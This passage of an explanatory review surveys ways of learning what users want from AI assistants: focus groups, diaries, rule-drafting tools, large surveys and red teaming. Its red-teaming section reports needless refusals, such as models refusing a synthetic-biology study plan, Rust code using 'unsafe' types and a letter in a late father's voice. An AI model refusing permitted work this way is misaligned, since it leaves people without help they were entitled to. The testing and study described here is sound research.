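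The results also depend on how the rules are categorized. A focus-group rule against prejudice towards racial or religious groups counts as "impartial", but a developer's rule about freedom from discrimination counts as "rights-respecting". The two rules are nearly the same, so Claude's zero under "impartial" doesn't mean that its developers overlooked discrimination.

The participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. In the African American sessions, people discussed an answer that attributed the shortage of Black workers in technology to unequal access to computers and the internet. One participant called it "partly correct" because it left out that states don't provide the same services to Black schools. A Latino participant pointed out a double standard in how chatbots describe other countries, saying it would be strange if a simple question about the United States brought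 up gun violence and a poor human rights record. A trainer could test for that by asking the same question about twenty countries and comparing the answers.

The differences between the four communities are based on very few rules. Consideration for the user makes up 19 per cent of the entries from the female-identifying groups and none of those from the Latino groups, but that is a difference of four entries. Bergman and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. They acknowledge that participants neither talked to the chatbot themselves nor wrote the rules, and they suggest giving participants more say in choosing the conversations and drafting the rules. They also want to repeat the process with other communities, inside and outside the United States.

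### What two groups meant by "bias"

In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give participants much of that control. They wanted to find out which qualities people think a model should have in a particular use, without giving them a list such as "helpful" and "harmless". They tried their process on a history tutor for high-school students, with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all US citizens, and 15 working professionals from India.

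The process has four stages. In *familiarize*, participants learn what the model is for and how to label its answers. The practice examples come from an unrelated subject so that they don't suggest what to write. In *interact*, participants ask the tutor whatever they like. In *reflect*, they label its answers with the values they see in them, then group their own labels. In *discuss*, each participant first picks and defines three qualities alone and presents them to the others. The group then agrees on a list with definitions and examples. Finally, each person privately rates the definitions and ranks the qualities again.

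People labelled the same text very differently. The MIT students all read a short answer about Thanksgiving that described the 1621 meal the Pilgrims shared with the Wampanoag. Their labels included "factual", "dry", "incomplete" and "racially biased".

Both groups often used the word "bias". According to Soni and colleagues, the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students were more concerned with race and cultural framing, such as how the tutor described slavery and Indigenous people. Some MIT students also wrote "colonial bias" and "religious bias", so the labels overlap more than this contrast suggests. But a developer who only counted the word would have seen a single common complaint and might have addressed only some of the problems users meant by it.

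The groups had also asked about different things. The MIT students' topics included Malcolm X and the American South, and the Indian participants' included colonial rule and Kashmir. Apart from a small shared set, people labelled their own conversations, and someone who has asked about the American South has more chances to notice racial bias. So the difference may come partly from the conversations, not only from what each group cares about. Soni and colleagues suggest that participants should also label some of each other's conversations, which would help separate the two explanations.

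Neither group's final list contains "bias". The closest entry on the MIT list is "cultural context", which covers whether the tutor explains how events affected different groups and distinguishes majority from minority perspectives. The Indian group's closest entry is "inclusive", which means including different key perspectives, such as those of the coloniser and the colonised. A rater could use either definition to judge an answer about the British Empire, but could hardly do so with the word "bias" alone.

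Some entries name an issue without settling how the assistant should handle it. One participant had learned at school that Gutenberg invented the printing press and only later heard about earlier printing in Korea and China. Someone remarked that an American student who asks about the first president obviously means George Washington, whereas the history of printing doesn't belong to one country. The MIT list has an entry for geographic breadth, but its definition leaves open whether the tutor should keep to what is relevant where the user lives or add global context. This is partly by design, because the process is meant to identify the dimensions that matter, not the best position on each. One participant found it hard to separate identifying a dimension from choosing a position on it, because taking a position had made the value visible.

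Labelling is an unfamiliar task that takes time to teach. Early in the pilot, participants wrote labels such as "summary" and "introduction", which describe parts of an answer but not its merits. The labels improved after the researchers changed the training, and they now recommend testing whether participants understand the task before they start labelling.

Soni and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot can't show what either community wants. They didn't choose representative groups, and men were over-represented in both. They had also instructed the tutor to teach students in India, so the MIT students were judging a tool that wasn't meant for them. For a real history tutor, they would recruit teachers, students and civil society groups, and include people from schools with few resources.

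### Failures that users bring themselves

A diary lets participants collect an assistant's answers from their own work. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 academic researchers to spend two weeks noting moments when a language model's response didn't quite fit the situation. In each entry, participants recorded what they had wanted, what the model did, how they reacted and how the exchange ended. This avoids many of the memory problems that interviews have.

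The participants then met in groups of three, mostly with people from related fields, for workshops of about three hours. Each person presented two entries. The group discussed what had happened, why it mattered and which value was at stake, without a list of values to choose from. Later they chose one kind of failure and designed ways for users to deal with it.

Many entries were about plain failures, such as invented sources and wrong quotations. One participant asked for help with code and got "bulletproof" fixes that didn't work. Another asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American ones. A third spent longer prompting the model for a figure than drawing it would have taken. When the groups discussed why these failures mattered, they named research integrity, replicability and intellectual humility. Arzberger and colleagues observe that these values rarely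 came up explicitly but became visible when something went wrong, as must-be needs do.

They conclude that people experience misalignment less as abstract ethical violations than as unexpected responses and breakdowns in a task or conversation. Their instructions made this result likely, because they asked participants for responses that didn't fit. Some entries also raised ethical problems by any standard. A participant planning a study asked the model about handling distress, and it suggested that her design fell short of its own approach because she wasn't involving people in the middle of a mental health crisis. Still, someone who asked the participants only about "ethical problems with AI" would probably never have heard about the bulletproof code, although it directly affects whether their research is reliable.

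Arzberger and colleagues recruited all 12 participants through their own academic networks, so we may learn little from the diaries about people who use an assistant for recipes or tax forms. Participants also found it hard to turn a value into a design. The clearer proposals included a map showing which parts of the world an answer draws on and a daily limit on use, but several remained vague. The researchers think their broad definition of misalignment added to the difficulty, and they plan to try the method in other settings. They also warn against making users responsible for repairs. Several participants didn't always want to correct the model, so the researchers would make this optional and ask for it mainly when the stakes are high.

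### Testing a rule while writing it

A group can agree on a rule that turns out badly once a model follows it. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyPad*, noticed this problem when they observed nine mental health experts drafting rules with OpenAI over 15 weeks in 2024. The experts wrote, for example, that the model should not minimise a user's feelings, but they couldn't see the rule's effects because they had no model that followed their draft. One expert said that a rule may look good and still have an unexpected consequence.

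The researchers then built PolicyPad, a shared document linked to a model that follows the rules written in it. A group starts with a few example conversations and drafts rules together. Each member has a private panel where they can regenerate the model's answers under the current draft or continue a conversation to see where the rules fail. Anyone can bring an answer into the shared document for the group to rewrite. Another model then suggests a rule that would bring the first model's answer closer to the rewrite.

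Feng and colleagues tested the tool with 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, in eight groups of two to four. One group of lawyers wrote that the model should find out the user's jurisdiction before giving a full answer. Another wanted it to answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Mental health experts asked for crisis information to be short, with little text around it. These rules may well reflect needs that users can't state, since somebody with a legal problem may not know that the answer depends on where they live. But the participants were professionals, not people looking for help, so the groups couldn't show how users would feel about being questioned first.

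Each group also used a simpler version of the tool. The researchers compared all the rules with published ones, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and judged 40 of the rules from PolicyPad (51.9 per cent) to be new, against 10 (18.2 per cent) from the simpler version. Both versions let the experts test rules on a model, so the difference is not evidence that such testing helps. PolicyPad added the built-in example conversations, a checklist for good rules and the suggested rules. The experts accepted every suggestion, so some of the novelty may have come from the model that made the suggestions.

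Judging novelty was also difficult. A language model did the first screening, and the two researchers who reviewed the rest agreed only moderately before discussing their differences (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Other experts in the same field rated the two sets of rules about equally important and agreed with them about equally. The sessions themselves provide better evidence for testing. Experts using either version saw the model overstep (for instance, by judging whether a risk was worth taking), changed the draft, and checked whether the next answer was better.

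### What people say in front of others

Feng and colleagues noticed that participants tended to agree with each other and rarely challenged anyone directly. They think people may have wanted to seem diplomatic, especially with colleagues they had just met. Agreement within a group may therefore only mean that nobody wanted to argue. But views differed between groups. Some lawyers thought it irresponsible for a model to suggest legal action, while others saw no problem because a model isn't bound by lawyers' professional rules.

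Confident speakers cause a related problem. In the DeepMind study, the rules came from what people said in the sessions, and a single comment could become a rule. A talkative participant could therefore produce several, while someone who had rated an answer as inappropriate but kept quiet might produce none. The moderator had people take turns, which helps, but they could still hold back what they didn't want to say. A user who doesn't understand a term in her own report is even less likely to admit it to five strangers than to one interviewer.

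Private ratings before and after a discussion help show whether participants mean what they say in the group. If someone defends an answer in the group but still rates it low afterwards, she was probably being polite. If her private rating has changed too, the others may have persuaded her, or she may have deferred to them. The reasons participants write down before the session are the most independent evidence, because nobody has heard anyone else yet. Researchers could draft rules from these reasons first and then see what the discussion adds.

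Group size also matters. The MIT group had only six students, who met in person and had time to write detailed definitions. The Indian group had twelve people on a video call and lost time to technical problems. Its list has eleven entries, compared with the students' six, and two of the eleven have the same requirement, that an answer cover all key aspects of the matter. Some of its members said consensus was hard to reach because they lacked time, and others blamed their own inflexibility.

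Soni and colleagues warn that groups can reproduce the power relations of the wider society, so that people with less standing go unheard. They recommend holding smaller sessions for people with particular experiences, and bringing in researchers or advocates to help centre marginalised views. Smaller sessions seem the safer choice, since an expert can easily become another confident speaker. But separate groups are less likely to hear objections from outsiders. Feng and colleagues propose further rounds with conversations chosen to bring out a known disagreement. For example, mental health experts who disagree about whether a model should act like a therapist could look at several conversations in which it does, and say where it should have stopped.

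## Surveys of stated preferences

A survey puts the same questions to hundreds or thousands of people, so it can show how many users share a complaint. A focus group can't show this, though it can show that two people mean different things by "bias". Survey respondents also answer alone, so no confident speaker can sway them. But a survey collects only stated preferences, so it is a poor way to discover needs that people take for granted, unless a question happens to mention them.

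### What each kind of question captures

Several of the findings below come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 English speakers online and asked what they wanted from an AI model. Most participants then talked to several models and scored the answers. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 23 countries were each the birthplace of only one participant.

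On a *rating scale*, people say how strongly they agree with a statement. PRISM's participants moved a slider to show how important it was that a model gives factual and informative answers, and the position became a score from 0 to 100. The average scores for factuality, fluency and helpfulness all fell between 86 and 89. Because people can rate everything highly, a developer can't tell from these scores which quality to give up when two of them conflict. Participants disagreed about whether a model needs to match people's values, with widely spread scores that averaged 54.

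A *forced choice* makes people set priorities. In a survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic (2026) asked respondents to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48 per cent included curing diseases. Respondents could select as many fears as they liked from a list of 20 harms, and 64 per cent were worried about job losses. Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures aren't comparable. With three picks from 17 options, the average hope can get at most 18 per cent, whereas every fear could in principle reach 100, so the figures don't show that Americans are more fearful than hopeful.

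People can also *rank several answers and give reasons*. This suits tacit needs, as do the pairwise comparisons that developers use in training, but those comparisons don't include people's reasons. An *open question* gives respondents no answers to compare or options to choose from, so they can raise something the researchers never considered, but only if it occurs to them.

### Writing an ideal dialogue

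Researchers can also ask people to write the conversation they would like to have. *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (Völkel, Buschek and colleagues, 2021) asked 205 British people to do this before ChatGPT existed. They wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines for eight everyday situations, such as lying awake at night or playing loud music next door to sensitive neighbours, and for a ninth of their own. The researchers told them to ignore technical limits. They produced 1,835 dialogues, which averaged 44 words.

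People who would never write "proactive" on a questionnaire can show what they mean by it when they write a dialogue with an assistant. In one example, the user asks for film times and the assistant also offers to book a ticket. About 83 per cent of participants wrote at least one dialogue in which the assistant anticipated a next step like this, and 59 per cent gave it knowledge about the user, such as their schedule or taste in music. Forty per cent included small talk, although earlier studies had found small talk with assistants unwelcome.

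Participants differed more over the assistant's character. Thirty-nine per cent had it give an opinion at least once, but only 8 per cent let it contradict the user. Forty-five per cent included humour in their dialogues. Nearly all of them used it in the scenario about entertaining friends, so the figure doesn't show that they want jokes at other times.

The main weakness of the format is that it asks people to imagine a "perfect" assistant. A perfect assistant never invents a film time, so nobody writes a line asking it not to, and the dialogues omit must-be needs. They also omit drawbacks. For example, a third of the dialogues began without the user calling the assistant by name, which implies that it was always listening. Völkel and colleagues note that people in other research disliked that idea, and suggest that their own participants may not have thought about it. They treat the dialogues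 as a first step in design, to be followed by tests of working prototypes.

### What 1,500 people asked for

PRISM's survey also included an open question, which asked participants to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to write two to five sentences about the traits it should always show and anything they didn't want to see. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded all 1,500 answers for the values they mention. The table gives some of the results, with several value names put in plainer words.

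| Value | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 (49%) | 0 | 0 |
| Support and friendliness | 348 (23%) | 8 | 6 |
| Usefulness | 334 (22%) | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 (22%) | 4 | 4 |
| Protection from harm | 319 (21%) | 10 | 0 |
| Being easy to understand | 291 (19%) | 0 | 1 |
| Careful reasoning | 276 (18%) | 0 | 0 |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 183 (12%) | 3 | 17 |
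| Human-likeness | 131 (9%) | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 (7%) | 18 | 38 |
| Privacy | 30 (2%) | 7 | 4 |
| Influencing users | 12 (1%) | 5 | 265 |

Only truthfulness came close to half, and people did not all mean the same thing by it. Most used a single word such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained further, some wanted the model to present every side and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned scientific processes such as peer review. A few wanted the truth even when it is unpopular, and rejected "political correctness". These views can conflict, so an answer that follows the experts may not seem truthful to everyone. One PRISM participant asked a model about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda.

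Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people held each view, and the views can overlap, since someone who wants good sources may also want to hear several sides. The answers show that "be truthful" is too vague an instruction for a rater, but not how deep the disagreement goes. A quite common and more usable request was for the model to admit when it doesn't know, which a trainer can test with questions that have no known answer.

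Of the 229 people who mentioned human-likeness, 57 per cent wanted it and 33 per cent rejected it. Supporters asked for warmth and natural conversation, and some wanted the model to show empathy even though they knew it would be false. Opponents wanted the model to keep its distance, and a few feared that it would replace human relationships.

Respondents made 162 comments about guardrails, which are limits on what a model will say or do. Of these, 65 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent against. Critics often called guardrails censorship, but one respondent described asking a model to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent and being refused. This account is more useful to a developer than a vote against guardrails, because it identifies a reasonable request that a safety rule blocked.

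Many respondents also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it may do on request. For example, it should not use abusive language or sound human unless the user asks. Others named limits that no request should override, such as never recommending anything illegal. The question had invited people to consider different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling, but had not suggested that users could switch a behaviour on. Defaults and exceptions like these are easy to write into a rule. A rule that the assistant leaves figures unchanged by default and rounds them on request would serve the manager with the sales report well.

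Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations to see how stated wishes compared with behaviour. They found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. These are very few cases, from 2023 models, but they are a reminder that someone can sincerely want the truth and still fail to reward it because they can't tell which answer is true.

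### How far to trust the counts

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first had a language model read the answers one after another and build its own list of codes. The early codes were useful and coherent, but as the model read more answers, the codes became too broad or duplicated each other, and the model rarely corrected this. The researchers therefore adapted an existing list of human values. One person applied it to every answer, and a second independently coded a tenth of them.

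The two people's agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Kappa compares the observed share of agreement, $p_o$, with the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose that each coder finds a certain value in 10 answers out of 100. If they each marked 10 at random, they would still agree on about 82, mostly because both would leave the same answers unmarked. A kappa of 0.49 means that they agree on about 91, but only about five of the 10 answers each coder marked were also marked by the other.

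The figure of 0.49 is an average over all the values, and agreement on some of them was probably better. The coders had different but consistent ideas of what counted as friendliness or as adapting to the user, so another coder might have reported a very different figure from the 23 per cent for friendliness. The overall order seems more reliable, because a language model that applied the finished list to all the answers put nine of the same values in its top ten. However, the main human coder had seen the model's results before coding, so the two were not fully independent.

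### Ranked answers with reasons

OpenAI publishes a specification for its models, called the Model Spec. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares this document with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom were in the United States. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 invented prompts for which the best response is a matter of opinion, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking. They also rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own.

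A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected this reading. The model might therefore choose a popular answer even where the text doesn't support it, which would make the Model Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

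OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the text. In one, a model searched for patterns, suggested changes, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. The researcher, unlike the automated method, inferred that participants would want a model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response takes far longer and would be hard with many more people.

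Some proposals only clarified unclear wording, because participants wanted what the Model Spec already intended. Others would have changed its principles. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside on principle or because they were impractical. It was less likely to change rules that have more authority in the Model Spec. It was also cautious where it thought the rankings left out an important consequence. For instance, someone who ranks four answers to a political question has no reason to consider what would happen if campaigns used the same permission to target millions of voters. Participants also judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence.

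These are good reasons not to treat a ranking as a vote on policy. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so it couldn't check whether it had understood the participants.

### Criteria that participants wrote themselves

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria from the same survey. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant rated six supplied criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could then add and rate their own. After the researchers removed unusable material, 986 prompts remained, with about 15 criteria each.

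In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. One participant wrote in that the model should avoid encouraging the manager to advertise jobs for men only "or suggesting it through other means". This person had foreseen an answer that avoids openly sexist wording but still helps the manager discriminate. A supplied criterion such as "warn about the legal risks" wouldn't rule out that answer.

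The criteria for another prompt, about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, include an objection to any hint that poorer people are lazy. Few people would think of this if asked in a survey what makes a good answer about economics, because they would take it for granted. Unlike supplied criteria, those that participants write themselves can reveal must-be needs that the researchers hadn't thought of, and they are often specific enough for a rater to check. However, participants had seen six examples before writing their own, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that the examples may have influenced them.

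Nobody else saw what a participant wrote in, so each of these criteria has a rating from one person, whereas about 17 people on average worked on each prompt. This makes it impossible to say how many share the concern. It also complicates the scoring. When an answer meets a criterion, it earns

$$\bar{r} \times n^{1/4},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average rating and $n$ is the number of people who gave one. A criterion that its only author rates +10 is worth 10 points. A supplied criterion that 16 people rate +5 on average is also worth 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. This helps to preserve rare needs, but it also means that one enthusiast can count as much as 16 people who mildly agree. Showing the written-in criteria to a second group of participants would help to separate the two.

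The criteria also conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires the model to leave out moral commentary, and another requires it to point out the drawbacks for women. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

In a follow-up study, 982 people, including 297 newcomers, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. So the criteria that people state after looking at real answers modestly predict what others will choose.

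### Whether people want an assistant at all

A study in which everyone ranks answers assumes that everyone wants an answer from an AI. Anthropic asked its American respondents how much AI involvement they would like in 14 tasks in their jobs. For most tasks, a majority wanted none. Even for research and data analysis, where people thought AI was most capable, nearly half wanted none.

Fifty-six per cent of respondents worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. This may point to a need for help that leaves some of the thinking to the user, but the survey was about AI in general, so it doesn't show when an assistant should give a hint instead of an answer. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent who trusted independent experts. This low trust is a problem for surveys in which a company chooses the questions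 and decides which answers to act on.

### Why surveys under-report unstated needs

People answer surveys quickly, with whatever comes to mind. PRISM's participants typically wrote about 40 words in answer to the open question, and half of them finished the whole survey of around 20 questions within 13 minutes. Just under half mentioned truthfulness in that open answer. But when all participants rated the importance of factual answers in the same survey, the average was close to 90 out of 100, so most of those who hadn't mentioned truthfulness presumably wanted it too.

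Privacy is a more extreme case. Only 2 per cent of PRISM's participants asked for it, but when Anthropic named it in a question, 56 per cent of Americans wanted the government to act on it. The questions and the people differ too much for an exact comparison, but the first figure is poor evidence that users don't mind what happens to their data. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale themselves say that people probably left out features they take for granted.

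A list of options reminds people of what they forgot, but it also shapes the result, as does a list of prompts. OpenAI built its prompts around parts of the Model Spec that seemed open to dispute, such as fairness and political opinions. Its survey was therefore likely to turn up disagreements about speech but unlikely to reveal altered figures in a summary, so it can't show which of the two bothers users more.

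Respondents can also ask for sources, counterarguments and historical background without having to read any of it. This can lead to *hypothetical bias*, the difference between what people say they would want or do in an imagined situation and what they do when the choice is real. Kano's paired question is open to the same bias. Hitzig and colleagues point out that an answer meeting all the criteria for the basic income prompt would be far too long.

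PRISM offers a rough check, because participants said after each conversation how much various qualities had influenced their choice of answer. The correlation between a quality's importance in the survey and its importance in these choices ranged from 0.15 for factuality to 0.30 for safety, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These low figures may reflect strong hypothetical bias, but they could also have other causes. Nearly everyone rated factuality highly in the survey, so the ratings varied too little to predict much. Factuality also matters less when someone asks for a joke or encouragement. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the link. Even if people mean what they say, their general priorities are clearly a poor guide to their particular choices.

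Researchers can reduce the bias by including the trade-off in the question. For example, they could show the manager two one-page summaries, one of which leaves out two lines of sales results to make room for the warning about missing regions, and ask which she would send to the board. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also recommend telling respondents about trade-offs.

### What surveys do better than interviews

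Once a team suspects that a need exists, a survey is the obvious way to find out how common it is. In PRISM, 76 people, or 5 per cent of the sample, opposed human-likeness. A team that interviewed 18 people drawn at random from that sample would have a 39 per cent chance of not meeting anyone who opposed it.

Large samples also allow comparisons between groups. Among PRISM's participants, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for support and friendliness, and people with a graduate degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these results exploratory and warn that they might disappear if researchers asked about each value directly. Anthropic found that 46 per cent of people who use AI at work every day worry about dependency, compared with 62 per cent of those who never use it at work. Interviews with paying subscribers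 would never reach the second group. The comparison can't show that using AI reduces worry, because people who were less worried may have been more willing to start using it.

The choice of survey participants can change which assistant people end up with. Kirk and colleagues tested this by drawing small samples from their American participants, letting each sample choose the model it rated highest, and checking how everyone else had rated that model. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the wider group liked less. Samples of 100 men chose models that were worse for the group as a whole than those chosen by representative samples of the same size. Samples of 100 white people chose models that were better on average but worse for participants who weren't white, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed.

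## Rules written from failures found by red teaming

Few people would write in a survey that an assistant should not invent sources, but a student who looks for an article the assistant cited and finds that it doesn't exist will notice the problem at once. In *red teaming*, people deliberately probe an assistant for such failures, before or after its release. To turn a failure into a rule, someone must also say what the assistant should have done.

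### From an invented citation to a rule

Suppose a tester asks an assistant for three journal articles on the history of lighthouse keeping in Norway. The assistant gives two real articles and one that does not exist, with a plausible title, two authors, page numbers and the name of a real journal.

The tester records the request, the whole answer, the passage at fault and her reason for objecting to it. Here the reason is that a student could waste an afternoon looking for the article, or cite it in an essay. Testers also need a way to record doubt. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) added a "Not Sure" label to a testing tool that had offered only "Pass" and "Fail", because people's idea of a failure changes as they see more cases. For example, if an article is real but its page numbers are wrong, the tester may want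 to see a few more answers like it before she decides whether it is a failure.

Next she writes the answer the assistant should have given, in which it cites the two real articles and says it knows of no third. Knowing the failure isn't enough to determine this answer, because the assistant could also have avoided inventing an article by refusing to cite anything, which wouldn't have helped the student.

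She then writes a more general rule. When a user wants real sources, the assistant gives only those it has good reason to believe exist, marks any detail it is unsure of, and tells the user if there are fewer than they wanted. This rule covers a made-up court ruling, which "Do not invent journal articles" would miss. It also lets the assistant recommend a famous book whose year it can't confirm, which "Do not mention a source unless you are certain of every detail" would forbid.

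OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets a useful standard for such rules. A reader should be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Good reason to believe" probably does not meet this standard without examples. OpenAI's specification usually pairs an answer that follows a rule with one that breaks it, and the tester could do the same with the two-article and three-article answers.

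Last, the team tries the rule on requests that its author did not have in mind.

| New request | Good answer |
|---|---|
| Five books on the French Revolution | Five real books, without a string of warnings |
| Three court rulings on an obscure dispute | The rulings it knows of, and a note that there are fewer than three |
| A source for a claim that nobody has published | An admission that it knows of none |
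| A reading list by a professor in a novel | Invented titles |

Suppose the team tries 20 requests for which real sources are scarce and 20 that the assistant can easily fulfill. Before training on the rule, the assistant invented something in response to eight of the first 20, and afterwards to only one. But it now refuses six of the 20 easy requests, when it used to refuse none. A team that counted only inventions would miss these refusals. This team should add examples of confident answers to the rule and test again on new requests.

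### What failures reveal

An assistant's failures can expose must-be needs, much as a queue-jumper exposes the rules of a queue. People in a queue would struggle to list its rules, but they object as soon as a stranger walks to the front. If the stranger explains that he is only bringing his mother her glasses, they may discover that they also accept an exception. OpenAI lists public reports of failures and confusing cases, and patterns its staff notice in testing, among the usual reasons for changing its specification, but it doesn't say how many changes come from each.

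Many people object when a stranger jumps a queue, which is how we know they share the norm, but an unacceptable answer may have annoyed only one tester. Before writing a rule, the team should show the answer to other people and ask whether they mind.

Red teaming is particularly good at finding severe but rare harms because testers can look for them directly. Suppose one conversation in a million ends in such a harm. If a team interviews 20 people who have each had 500 conversations with the assistant, there is only a 1 per cent chance that any of them has experienced it. Yet an assistant that holds 100 million conversations a day would cause it about 100 times a day.

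They can also look for harms to people other than the user. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) includes a test request in which a user wants a paragraph telling his company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. If the assistant writes it, the board gets a false promise. The user is unlikely to complain about this in an interview, because he got what he wanted, and the board may never learn that an assistant was involved.

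### Prohibitions and needless refusals

When a tester finds an unacceptable answer, developers learn what to forbid. The tester won't learn that users would enjoy a short note on what the assistant cut from a page, because leaving out the note isn't a failure. Red teaming therefore misses most attractive needs. OpenAI describes the rules that no user or developer can override as "mostly prohibitive", though its specification also contains a larger set of defaults for things such as tone and objectivity. Developers can write positive rules, but they need other evidence to decide what to put in them.

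Refusing is often the easiest way for a model to obey a prohibition. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused to give a user a study plan for synthetic biology. Some of the larger models they tested also refused to write Rust code with "unsafe" types, though the word names an ordinary feature of that programming language, while smaller models answered. They attribute the biology refusal mainly to a separate filter, so a better-worded specification might not have prevented it. They call such refusals numerous but don't give a rate.

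It is sometimes hard to tell whether a refusal is needless. A user asked for a letter in her late father's voice on his birthday, with his nickname for her and his favourite sayings. Three Claude models offered sympathy but declined to write as her father. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was too cautious. Some bereaved people would agree, and others might find such a letter upsetting, but a red team can't find out how many people are in each group by collecting more refusals.

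### Who tests, and what they look for

Testers' backgrounds matter because testers decide what counts as a failure. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) invited 76 people found through papers and public collections of test prompts, and interviewed the 22 who accepted. All 22 create or reuse such collections and had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part.

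Some participants became interested in red teaming after seeing users share ways around an assistant's safeguards online. Others wanted to advance a technique, check models against the European Union's AI Act, or follow up a competition they had entered. Several cared most about fixing the failures they found. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through a very large space of possible prompts, so they valued finding many different failures efficiently. Finding failures this way is a reasonable engineering goal, but it gives red teamers little reason to ask whom a failure would hurt.

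Participants often ranked harms by their own judgment. One collected mostly prompts about illegal activity because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Another asked people about stigmas, read papers on them, and kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. These choices spread because ten of the 22 participants worked with collections that someone else had made. One participant found that most of the harmful actions in a popular collection were rewordings of each other, so the size of a collection doesn't show how many separate needs it covers.

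Nineteen of the 22 participants tested models with single prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that this misses harms that build up over a conversation, such as a chatbot that keeps flirting after the user has asked it to stop. Each message might look harmless to a rater on its own. They also argue that testers overlook the setting and the particular user. One participant noticed that "that's a good question", a common way to begin an answer in English, sounds strange in Korean. Others couldn't decide whether an answer was harmful, because the law differed between countries. Yet none of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

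The researchers recommend building tests around realistic conversations with particular groups, such as teenagers or older adults, and judging each conversation as it develops. Their case is convincing for harms that depend on persistence but weaker for stereotypes, which often appear at once. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a challenge in which people tested four models for cultural bias in everyday use. They worked in both English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. The trade magazine Campaign Asia reported that 86.1 per cent of the bias incidents appeared after a single prompt. That figure partly depends on how long testers kept talking, and this kind of test could not reveal a dependence on a chatbot that develops slowly.

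The interviews also can't show how companies test their own models, because few participants worked in industry. Some of the practices may be out of date too. One participant said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

### When affected people do the probing

One remedy is to recruit testers who know the harm from experience. The Singapore challenge brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and more than 300 other people took part online. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports that the testers helped choose the three main bias concerns for each country. It also recommends consulting local people about how bad an answer must be to count as harmful. But IMDA chose the overall subject. The challenge described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming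 Challenge* (2026) had more than 80 participants from 14 countries and was about data leaks, so it was unlikely to add much about stereotypes.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea. Many Koreans regard people from these universities as less able than those who studied in Seoul, and may hold this against them when hiring or even when choosing a spouse. The researchers excluded seven of the 117 volunteers whose questionnaire answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma.

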